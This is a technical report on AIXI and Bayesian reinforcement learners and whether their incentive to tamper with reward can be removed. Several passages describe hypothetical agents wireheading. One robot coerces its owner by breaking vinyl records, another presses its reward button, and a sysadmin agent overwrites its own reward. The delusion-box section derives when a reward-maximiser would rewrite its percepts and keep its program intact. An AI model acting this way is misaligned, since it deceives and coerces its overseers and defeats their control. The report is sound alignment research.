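# AIXI, universal agents and the incentive to tamper with reward: can it be removed from a Bayesian learner?

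## What is a Bayesian reinforcement learner?

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. It learns about its surroundings by Bayesian inference over every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it chooses the actions from which it expects the most reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that such an agent would give itself the maximum reward and neglect its task if it could alter its own inputs. Researchers have since proposed changing what the agent maximises, what it learns from, or how far ahead it plans. The argument and these proposals use the same few concepts from reinforcement learning and probability theory.

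### Agent, environment and value

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and usually a numerical reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a chess-playing agent as its running example. The agent's actions are moves, its observations might be camera images of the board, and it receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

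The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The world also has a state (where the pieces really are, whether the camera works, how good the opponent is), which the agent learns about only through its percepts. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, for every history. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an environment as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given a history and an action.

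Most of these agents maximise reward over the whole future, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less, and the discounted total from time $t$ on is the return:

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward. Discounting has no hard cut-off, but it implies a horizon. Kim and Lee's effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining weights sum to at most some chosen small amount. The first 44 steps hold 99% of the weight when $\gamma = 0.9$, and the first 459 do when $\gamma = 0.99$.

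The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after history $h$, is the return that the policy can expect there:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}[R_t \mid h]$$

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. The formula for value contains rewards, which are numbers inside percepts. The state of the chessboard enters the formula only through its effect on those numbers.

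### Beliefs as weights on environments

The chess agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent therefore keeps a class of candidate environments and gives each a weight, and its "belief" in an environment is just that weight. For example, the class might contain two environments, one with a weak opponent, where the agent wins 80% of its games, and one with a strong opponent, where it wins 20%. We ignore draws and treat a whole game as a single step.

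The prior is the weight that each candidate has before the evidence comes in. Prior weights are positive and add up to one:

$$w(\nu) > 0, \qquad \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) = 1$$

Let the weak opponent have 0.3 and the strong one 0.7. The likelihood is the probability that a candidate environment gave to the percept $e$ that the agent then received, after history $h$ and action $a$:

$$\nu(e \mid h, a)$$

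For a win it is 0.8 under the weak-opponent candidate and 0.2 under the other. The mixture is the agent's overall prediction, the average of the candidates' predictions by weight:

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here the mixture gives a win the probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, so the agent's expected reward from one game is 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24. The posterior is the weight after the evidence. Each candidate gains or loses according to how well it predicted the percept, compared with the mixture:

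$$w(\nu \mid e) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e \mid h, a)}{\xi(e \mid h, a)}$$

After a win, the weight on the weak opponent rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. After a loss, it falls to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next game. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) present this loop of acting, receiving a percept and reweighting as the common core of a family of agents.

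In the rest of this report, a Bayesian reinforcement learner is an agent that follows a policy that is optimal in the mixture. It plans as if the mixture were its environment, so its plans account for what it will learn along the way. For example, it may play a game partly to find out how good the opponent is. AIXI is the case in which the class contains every computable environment and the prior is Solomonoff's. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this prior as giving exponentially more weight to simpler environments.

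### Why a Bayesian cannot plan to change its mind in a chosen direction

A game of chess against the unknown opponent works as a test that is right 80% of the time. Before the game, the agent can work out both possible posteriors and how likely each one is. Its belief will be 0.63 with probability 0.38 and 0.10 with probability 0.62. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, which is the prior.

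This holds for any prior and any test. In the notation above,

$$\sum_{e} \xi(e)\, w(\nu \mid e) = \sum_{e} \xi(e)\, \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} = w(\nu)\sum_{e}\nu(e) = w(\nu)$$

The mixture's probabilities cancel, leaving the prior multiplied by a sum of probabilities that equals one. Statisticians say that beliefs form a martingale, the mathematical term for a fair game. Writers on AI alignment usually call the law "conservation of expected evidence", after the LessWrong post of that title.

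A belief can be more likely to rise than to fall and still obey the law, provided the possible fall is proportionately larger. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an analyst compares two hypotheses about a chance process. The first is that success and failure are equally likely, and the second is that the chance of success could be anything. After five successes in a row, the second hypothesis has a probability of 0.84. A sixth success, which the analyst considers about 80% likely, would raise that probability to 0.90, and a failure would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly, and the expected change would still be zero if the analyst looked a hundred observations ahead.

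An observer can control how much it learns, which changes the spread of its posteriors but not their average. If the chess agent could find a test that was right 95% of the time, its posteriors would be about 0.89 and 0.02, which are further apart than 0.63 and 0.10 but still average 0.30. If it didn't test at all, it would stay at 0.30. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the general result that every signal yields posteriors that average to the prior, and that for any spread of posteriors with that average, some signal yields it.

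The law comes with two conditions. The first is that the average uses the agent's own probabilities. Someone who already knows that the opponent is weak expects the agent's belief to move from 0.30 to about 0.52 after one game (0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.10). *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) states that, in general, the expected belief in the true hypothesis, calculated under that hypothesis, rises with each further observation. Bayesian agents therefore do learn, and outsiders with better information can foresee which way an agent's belief will move, although the agent itself cannot.

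The other condition is coherence, which means that the agent must use the same probabilities to predict and to update. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change my belief about whether there is milk, though seeing milk should. Suppose I look inside while holding a picture of milk in front of my eyes. If I treat what I see as ordinary evidence, I can predict in advance that I will come to believe there is milk. The chess agent could do the same by tampering with its sensor so that it always reports a win. If the agent's likelihoods account for the tampering, a reported win has probability one whether the opponent is weak or strong, so the report carries no information and the agent's belief that the opponent is weak stays at 0.30. But if the agent predicts that a win is certain to be reported and then updates as though the sensor were accurate,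 that belief rises to 0.63 every time, so the agent can change its own belief just by deciding to tamper.

### The reward channel

Between the chessboard and the number that the agent maximises lies a physical route, the reward channel. For a human judge it runs as follows:

state of the board → what the judge sees → the judge's verdict → wire and sensor → number received

In the 2016 model the judge, or "principal", looks at the state and emits an inner reward, which is 1 when the agent has won. The agent doesn't receive this number. It receives the output of a second function, which is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it. If the agent rewires its sensor, this function returns 1 whatever the judge has emitted. The judge always reports correctly in this model, and all interference happens after the judge. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement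 Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), a later report by the same two researchers, also considers interference at the earlier steps and gives at least one example for each.

The agent is meant to change the first item, the state of the board, by winning. But it could also interfere with any item to the right of that one.

The judge's observations can be misleading even when the equipment is intact. The 2018 report cites a real case from work on learning from human feedback, in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it only appeared to the human rater to be holding it. Similarly, a chess agent might move a piece while the judge is looking elsewhere.

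An agent can also tamper with the judge, the person or program that decides the reward. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it by remote control. The remote responds only to the owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted link, so the robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward is below the maximum. Securing the signal doesn't prevent this. If the judge is a program, an agent could tamper with it by changing its code. For instance, some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves in the game. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that a capable agent might use this bug to set its own score.

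The wire, the sensor and the stored number come last. The 2018 report describes a robot with a reward button on its head, which it learns to press by banging its head against a wall. It also describes an automated system administrator that finds its own reward among the variables in memory and overwrites it.

Many systems have no separate judge, and a program computes the reward from the agent's own observations, so the agent's camera is also part of the reward channel. A surveillance agent rewarded for low crime could black out its cameras, and it would then observe no crime. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations, generalizes this case.

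### Wireheading, reward corruption and incentive

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains. The rats could press a lever to stimulate what researchers took to be the pleasure centre, and they neglected food and sleep to keep pressing it. An artificial agent wireheads when it raises its observed reward by altering the reward channel or its own inputs instead of doing the task.

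Reward corruption is the wider term, covering any difference between the true reward and the observed reward, whatever the cause. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines the true reward as how the designer would evaluate a situation, and the observed reward as the number the agent receives. It models corruption with a function that can vary from state to state, leaving the true reward unchanged in most states and altering it in some. Corruption is worse than ordinary noise because noise averages out over many observations, while corruption might not.

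Their examples show how broad the term is. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to collect points indefinitely by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The designers had specified the wrong reward, and nobody had interfered with it. In another example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. This is a sensor fault, at least the first time. If the robot returns to the shower because of the short circuit, the case is hard to tell from wireheading. The 2017 definition has the advantage of covering both, so nobody needs to decide which it is. The distinction matters for other purposes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates exploiting a badly chosen reward function from interfering with the measurement itself, because only the second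 calls for a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

An agent has an incentive to perform an act if an optimal policy would gain expected reward by performing it. This doesn't mean that the agent feels an urge to perform the act, or that every system will perform it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, call such analysis an imperfect guide to behaviour that assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. Everitt and Hutter (2018) admit that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian. They study the ideal because its theory is consistent and because, they argue, any intelligent agent has reason to come closer to it.

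For example, the chess agent's expected reward from one honest game is −0.24. Suppose it can instead try to rewire its sensor, which succeeds with probability $p$, and that it forfeits the game if it fails. The expected reward from trying is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is more than −0.24 when $p$ exceeds 0.38. The agent has an incentive to tamper only above that threshold, although the agent and its reward scheme are the same on either side of it. A stronger player would need a higher probability of success before it had an incentive to tamper.

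To have an incentive to control something, an agent must also be able to influence it. Carey and colleagues note that, under an earlier definition, a chess program would always have an incentive towards its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of causing it. Under their own definition, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) develops under the name "instrumental control incentive", an agent has an incentive to control a variable if its decision can change its expected utility through that variable. This requires a causal path from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. A chess agent that cannot affect its sensor therefore has no incentive to tamper with it, however clever the agent is. If such a path exists, the agent may have an incentive, and a calculation like the one with $p$ is needed to tell whether it does.

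## How does AIXI choose its actions, and in what sense is it optimal?

The chess agent in the previous section considered two environments, and its designer had to choose both and set their weights. In 2000, Hutter introduced AIXI, an agent whose designer makes neither choice. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he describes taking the theory of rational decisions and replacing the unknown true environment with a universal mixture of candidate environments. The weight of each candidate depends on the length of the program that simulates it.

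### Programs as environments

A computer program can stand in for an environment if it takes in the agent's actions and prints percepts. One such program might contain the rules of chess, a strategy for the opponent and a rule for scoring. Given the agent's moves, it prints the camera images and rewards that would follow. AIXI's definition uses a single universal Turing machine $U$, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. If $q$ is the program, then

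$$U(q,\, a_1 a_2 \dots a_m) = e_1 e_2 \dots e_m$$

where the $a$'s are actions and the $e$'s are percepts. The machine has to print each percept before it reads the next action, so no action can alter an earlier percept.

Programs of this kind are deterministic, but a mixture of them can still represent chance. An opponent who tosses a coin before each move corresponds to many programs, one for each series of tosses, and the agent doesn't know which of them it faces. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also gives a version with probabilistic candidates. The two versions are equivalent for the theory, although the exact weights can differ.

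The weights come from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed them in the 1960s for predicting sequences. A program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight

$$2^{-\ell(q)}$$

A program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A three-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and a five-bit program 1/32. A program 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) connects the prior with two old maxims. Occam's razor favours simple explanations, and Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations. Solomonoff's prior does both, since it gives shorter programs more weight but never gives a program a weight of zero.

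The weights may add up to less than one, because some programs get stuck and never print another percept. Leike and Hutter mention that one could read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but they treat it only as a technical device.

### Learning by elimination

A deterministic program gives each percept a probability of either one or zero, so Bayesian updating becomes very simple. The agent discards every program that would have printed something other than what it has actually received. The surviving programs keep their weights relative to one another. To predict the next percept, the agent takes the weight of the survivors that print it and divides by the weight of all the survivors. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the general form of this rule:

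$$\xi(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \frac{\xi(e_1 \dots e_t \mid a_1 \dots a_t)}{\xi(e_1 \dots e_{t-1} \mid a_1 \dots a_{t-1})}$$

The method works very well for pure prediction. Suppose the agent only watches a series of zeros and ones, and always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight was at most one to begin with, so at most $2^{-n}$ is left after $n$ mistakes. But the true program is never eliminated, and if it is $K$ bits long, it contributes $2^{-K}$. The agent can therefore make at most $K$ mistakes, however long the series is.

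The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of something is the length of the shortest program for it. It depends on the machine $U$, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This matters little for prediction, since one universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes.

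### The AIXI equation

An agent that acts must also compare possible futures. Let $k$ be the current step and $m$ the last step whose reward counts. AIXI's next action is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,\bigl[\, r_k + \dots + r_m \,\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the history so far and then output the percepts $e_k \dots e_m$ in response to the planned actions $a_k \dots a_m$. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter identifies this sum as Solomonoff's prior with actions added. The term in square brackets is the total reward in that possible future.

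To the left of the bracket, sums over percepts alternate with maxima over actions. The sum over $e_m$ averages over what the last percept could be. The maximum over $a_m$ assumes that the agent will pick the best last action, given everything it has received by then. The same pair repeats for each earlier step, back to the present, where "arg max" selects the action with the highest result. (The weights in the equation don't add up to one, but dividing them all by the same total would not change which action wins.)

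Because the maxima and sums alternate, later actions can depend on earlier percepts. If all the maxima came before all the sums, the agent would choose a fixed list of actions in advance and could not adjust them to what it observed.

The equation stops at step $m$. Later papers mostly use discounting instead. If two actions tie, AIXI may take either.

### A worked example

Suppose that only two programs are consistent with the history, though in reality there would be infinitely many. The short program is three bits long and the long one is five, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when normalized. The agent can choose action L, which gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, or action R, which gives 0 under the short program and 1 under the long one.

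With only one step left, L is worth 0.5 and R is worth 0.2, so the agent takes L. With $m$ steps left, always taking L is worth $0.5m$. If the agent tries R first, the reward tells it which program is true. With probability 0.8 it receives nothing, goes back to L and collects 0.5 on each of the other $m-1$ steps. With probability 0.2 it receives 1 and stays with R. The value of trying R is therefore

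$$0.8 \times 0.5(m-1) + 0.2m = 0.6m - 0.4$$

This exceeds $0.5m$ only when $m$ is greater than 4.

| Steps left | Always L | Try R first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

AIXI has no built-in preference for novelty. It explores if and only if it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. *From AGI to ASI* contrasts this with the bonuses that some learning algorithms add for unfamiliar observations, which reward exploration whether or not it is useful.

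Discounting leads to a similar threshold. With the return defined as in the previous section, always taking L is worth 0.5 and trying R first is worth $0.4\gamma + 0.2$, so the agent explores only if $\gamma$ is greater than 0.75.

### What AIXI is guaranteed to achieve

AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with Solomonoff's prior as the weights. This optimality follows almost directly from the definition and holds only on average. In a particular environment, another agent may do much better, for example one whose designer knew the environment beforehand.

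Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence in 2007. They understood intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored a policy $\pi$ by its value in each one:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

A policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its value in the mixture. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does this score. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes a "heaven" where the reward is always 1 and a "hell" where it is always 0, whatever the agent does. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises value in the mixture by definition, so its score is evidence of intelligence only if the measure is a good one.

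Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, even one of doing nothing, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI. For any policy and any rival to it, the class contains an environment that leads both to the first point at which they act differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acted like the policy and 0 to one that acted like the rival. The rival does worse there, so it can't do at least as well in every environment.

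A third, more substantial result concerns self-optimising agents, whose average reward eventually matches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007) explains that Hutter proved the Bayes-optimal policy for a class of environments is self-optimising if any policy is self-optimising for that class. This covers many standard problems in which the agent can always return to where it was, so no mistake is permanent.

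The self-optimising guarantee does not cover the class of environments for which Hutter designed AIXI. Suppose that in one environment the left door leads to heaven and the right door to hell, and that in another the doors are reversed. An agent has to choose before it has any evidence, and whichever door it takes, it ends up stuck in hell in one of the two environments. Since both are computable, no policy is self-optimising for all computable environments.

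AIXI does learn the value of its own behaviour. Its estimate of the reward it will get if it keeps acting as it does converges to the true value. This guarantee applies only to the actions AIXI takes.

### How a Bayesian can stop exploring too early

The problem already arises in the two-program example if $\gamma$ is 0.7 and the long program is the true one. The agent takes L and receives 0.5. Both programs predicted this, so the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent faces the same choice again. It therefore takes L for ever and earns half of what it could have earned. Given its weights, the agent makes no error, because R always has a lower expected return than L.

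Orseau proved in 2010 that this failure is general. In some computable environments, AIXI's value never approaches the best possible value.

Leike and Hutter showed how badly AIXI can do with an unlucky prior. They take any computable policy, which they call a dogma, and construct an environment that enforces it. As long as the agent follows the dogma, the environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary universal mixture. Once the agent deviates, the reward is 0 forever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

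With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent's belief in the punishing environment is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Both candidates predict the same percepts under obedience, so this belief can change only if the agent disobeys. Disobedience yields at most 1 if the ordinary mixture is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at most about 0.09. The agent will therefore keep to the dogma, and leave the threat untested, as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying.

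For example, an agent might predict a series of bits and receive a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If the dogma predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI will follow it and earn an average of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would abandon the dogma, because later punishment doesn't affect its choice.

Another construction, the indifference prior, makes AIXI useless in a different way. It requires a fixed last step $m$. The machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions. The scrambling averages out over all the keys, so the agent's predictions for those $m$ steps don't depend on its actions, and every policy is optimal.

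Both priors are universal because they give every computable environment a positive weight. They differ from Solomonoff's usual prior only in the choice of the machine $U$. In 2009 Hutter wrote that AIXI would be a universal model without parameters if the optimality theorems for prediction carried over to it. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he called it "completely and essentially uniquely defined", in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open. The 2015 results contradict this, since choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior, and no constant bounds the harm from a bad choice as one does for prediction. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum of Legg-Hutter intelligence measured on another, and every computable policy scores close to the maximum on some machine.

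Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short translators in both directions between the machine and some reference machine. A dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it needs only four extra bits to run ordinary programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the dogma's description, and "do nothing" is a short description. The proposal also leaves open how to choose the reference machine.

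Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Any claim about what AIXI would do, including that it would tamper with its reward, therefore needs an assumption about its prior.

### Adding exploration

A modified agent can escape the trap by exploring more than its beliefs recommend. The simplest way is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts as if that environment were the true one for one effective horizon. Then it draws again.

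In the example, the agent draws the long program one time in five. When it does, it tries R, which settles the question. The chance that it has not tried R after 20 draws is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. An alternative, BayesExp, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy but spends one effective horizon gathering information whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold.

Aslanides and colleagues report that both methods are weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. The gap may reopen, but rarely enough that the average still shrinks to zero.

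The guarantee is limited because, at each moment, it compares the agent only with the best policy from the agent's present position. An agent that has walked into hell is doing as well as anyone can there, so the gap between it and the best policy is zero. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could meet the criterion by walking into traps, and that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. AIXI's caution is sometimes right, but no known criterion identifies when.

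Exploration also takes time. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran small versions of these agents in a 10 × 10 maze where one tile gave a reward with probability 0.75. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found that tile within the first 50 steps, and it was far slower to get started than an approximation of AIXI. It spent whole horizons acting on guesses that turned out to be irrelevant. It still beat a standard algorithm, Q-learning with random exploration.

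### Why no computer can run AIXI

To apply Solomonoff's prior exactly, the agent would have to know what every program prints. Some programs run forever without printing their next percept, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can still approximate the probability of a percept sequence from below, by running more programs for longer and adding each program's weight when it prints that sequence, but there is no way to compute how much weight remains to be added.

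AIXI's actions are harder to compute than its predictions. Meulemans and colleagues note that no program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle eventually on AIXI's action. Such a program does exist for a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small tolerance of the best one.

A computable agent can nevertheless score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. Because later rewards are discounted, a table listing AIXI's responses for the first $k$ steps would score almost as well when $k$ is large enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a table for 459 steps would come within 0.01 of AIXI's Legg-Hutter intelligence. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody has a way to fill it in.

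Practical approximations shrink both the class of environments and the search through possible futures. The best-known early one is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context-tree weighting, an efficient mixture of models that predict the next symbol from a limited stretch of recent history. It also uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample possible futures instead of computing the full alternation of maxima and sums. Sampling saves a lot of computation, because planning ten steps ahead exactly means comparing over a million futures even with only two actions and two percepts.

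The choice of class affects behaviour at this scale too. Aslanides gave his approximation of AIXI two models of the maze. With the first, the agent knew the layout and that only one tile gave reward, so it stopped searching once it found that tile. With the second, it modelled each tile separately, kept exploring after it found the only rewarding tile, and collected less reward.

### Agents that predict themselves

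Self-AIXI, a more recent variant that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it. It keeps a mixture over environments and another over policies, and uses the second to make these predictions. At each step it estimates how much reward would follow each action if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. As it observes itself improving on its predicted behaviour in this way, it learns to predict that it will keep making such improvements.

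Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but their proof relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. Kim and Lee's own version takes a random action with a small fixed probability. They prove without those assumptions that its value eventually stays within a chosen tolerance of the best possible.

Their main proposal, AIQI, also drops the model of the environment. It predicts only the return that will follow each available action, using its record of past actions, percepts and returns. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, and occasionally a random one. A return isn't known until its rewards have arrived, so the agent records returns only at intervals long enough for that to happen.

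Kim and Lee prove that the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually falls below any fixed tolerance and stays there. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can do this for tolerances below 1/4, so AIXI can't either. But AIQI learns properly only from its own behaviour. If it starts from another policy's history, it may learn the value of that policy's actions and never find the best ones, even in cases where AIXI would.

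The guarantee requires the agent's class of candidates to contain the truth, a condition known as a grain of truth. For AIQI, the truth includes how AIQI itself will behave, which depends on the class. AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains another AIXI. No program can simulate the other agent, so no candidate is correct and the theorems about learning no longer apply.

One solution adds a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about the behaviour of programs that themselves consult the oracle, and it randomises its answer when a definite one would lead to a contradiction. The oracle allows a class to contain the agents that reason about that class.

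Meulemans and colleagues apply this idea to embedded agents. Such an agent has a mixture over "universes", each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so its own choices count as evidence about the rest of the world. If it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can infer from its decision to cooperate that the copy will cooperate too. AIXI does not make this inference because it treats its actions as free inputs.

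In all of these variants, the agent still maximises the sum of the rewards in its percepts. AIQI has no model of the world, and so no model of the reward channel, but if an action leads to higher rewards, it will learn to predict that and prefer the action.

### Where the equation puts the agent and the reward

The AIXI equation makes two assumptions that matter for tampering. One is that the agent stands outside its environment. A candidate program receives only the agent's actions and returns only percepts. Since AIXI is incomputable, no candidate can contain it. AIXI could learn that smashing a certain metal box is followed by zero reward, but none of its hypotheses represents the box as the place where its own decisions are made. Its hypotheses also don't allow any action to change the equation by which it will choose the next one. Real machines, by contrast, are run by their environment,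 which therefore always has more capacity than they do. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start from this view of the agent in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*.

The other assumption, which comes from the formula for value, is that reward is just part of the percept. One candidate program may print 1 when the agent checkmates its opponent, and another when the sensor's wire carries a certain voltage. As long as nobody touches the wire, both fit the history equally well, and AIXI gives more weight to the shorter one. The equation has no term for which of the two the designer intended.

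## What does a universal agent do when it can alter its own inputs or code?

The AIXI equation adds up the rewards in the agent's percepts, whatever produces them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out what such an agent would do, first if it could rewrite its own percepts, and then if its program were also part of the environment and could be changed. They concluded that a reward-maximiser would give itself the maximum reward and otherwise act only to keep its program intact. They reached similar conclusions about two agents that receive no reward.

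Others had partly anticipated the conclusion about reward. In a LessWrong wiki article, Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013) trace it to a 2005 post to the SL4 mailing list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not use that channel to train it. In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter also thought that it might hack into its reward, but that it would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. Ring and Orseau reached nearly the opposite view when they analysed survival.

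### The delusion box

The delusion box is any mechanism through which an agent can directly change its percepts before they arrive. Ring and Orseau place it between the agent and an "inner environment", which for the chess agent would contain the board, the opponent, the judge and the sensor. Each action then has two parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\; a^e_t \rangle$$

The part $a^e_t$ is an ordinary act, such as a chess move. The part $d_t$ is a program for the box. The inner environment responds to the move with a percept $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

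$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At the start, the box runs a program that changes nothing. The chess agent could replace it with one that sets the reward to 1 and leaves the camera image unchanged. The inner environment has no access to this program, so neither the opponent nor the judge can react to it.

A delusion box and the inner environment together make up one computable environment, which AIXI's class of environments already contains, so AIXI needs no new definition to handle the box. It has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign the box as high a probability as their arguments require.

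They compare four agents built on one template:

$$v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid h, a)\, v(hao)$$

Here $u$ is a utility function that scores each history, $w$ is the weight of each time step, and $\rho$ is the agent's mixture. The template gives AIXI if $u$ is the latest reward and $\rho$ comes from Solomonoff's prior. The four agents differ only in $u$ and $w$.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
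|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward received, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each worth half the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the weight of all programs still consistent with the history | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

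### The reward-maximiser's threshold

An agent that is certain the box exists does best by using it, since the box gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. An uncertain agent has to weigh using the box against earning reward without it. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

Ring and Orseau compare the least that the agent can expect from using the box with the most that it can expect from not using it. If it uses the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and, at worst, nothing otherwise. If it works honestly, it gets $\bar r$ when the box exists and at most 1 otherwise. Per step, this gives

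$$V_{\text{box}} \ge P, \qquad V_{\text{honest}} \le P\,\bar r + (1-P)$$

The agent is sure to prefer the box once the lower bound for using it exceeds the upper bound for honest work:

$$P > P\,\bar r + 1 - P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

| Expected honest reward $\bar r$ | Belief in the box that suffices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

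The better an agent does at its task, the more confident it must be before it uses the box. At $\bar r = 1$ the confidence threshold reaches 1, because the box can't give the agent more reward than it already earns from the task.

These numbers are the latest point at which the agent will switch, and it may switch much earlier. Both bounds favour honest work by assuming that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work earns the maximum reward in a world without a box. If honest work instead earns $\bar r$ in both worlds, the agent switches when $P$ exceeds $\bar r$, which lowers the threshold in the second row from 0.67 to 0.5.

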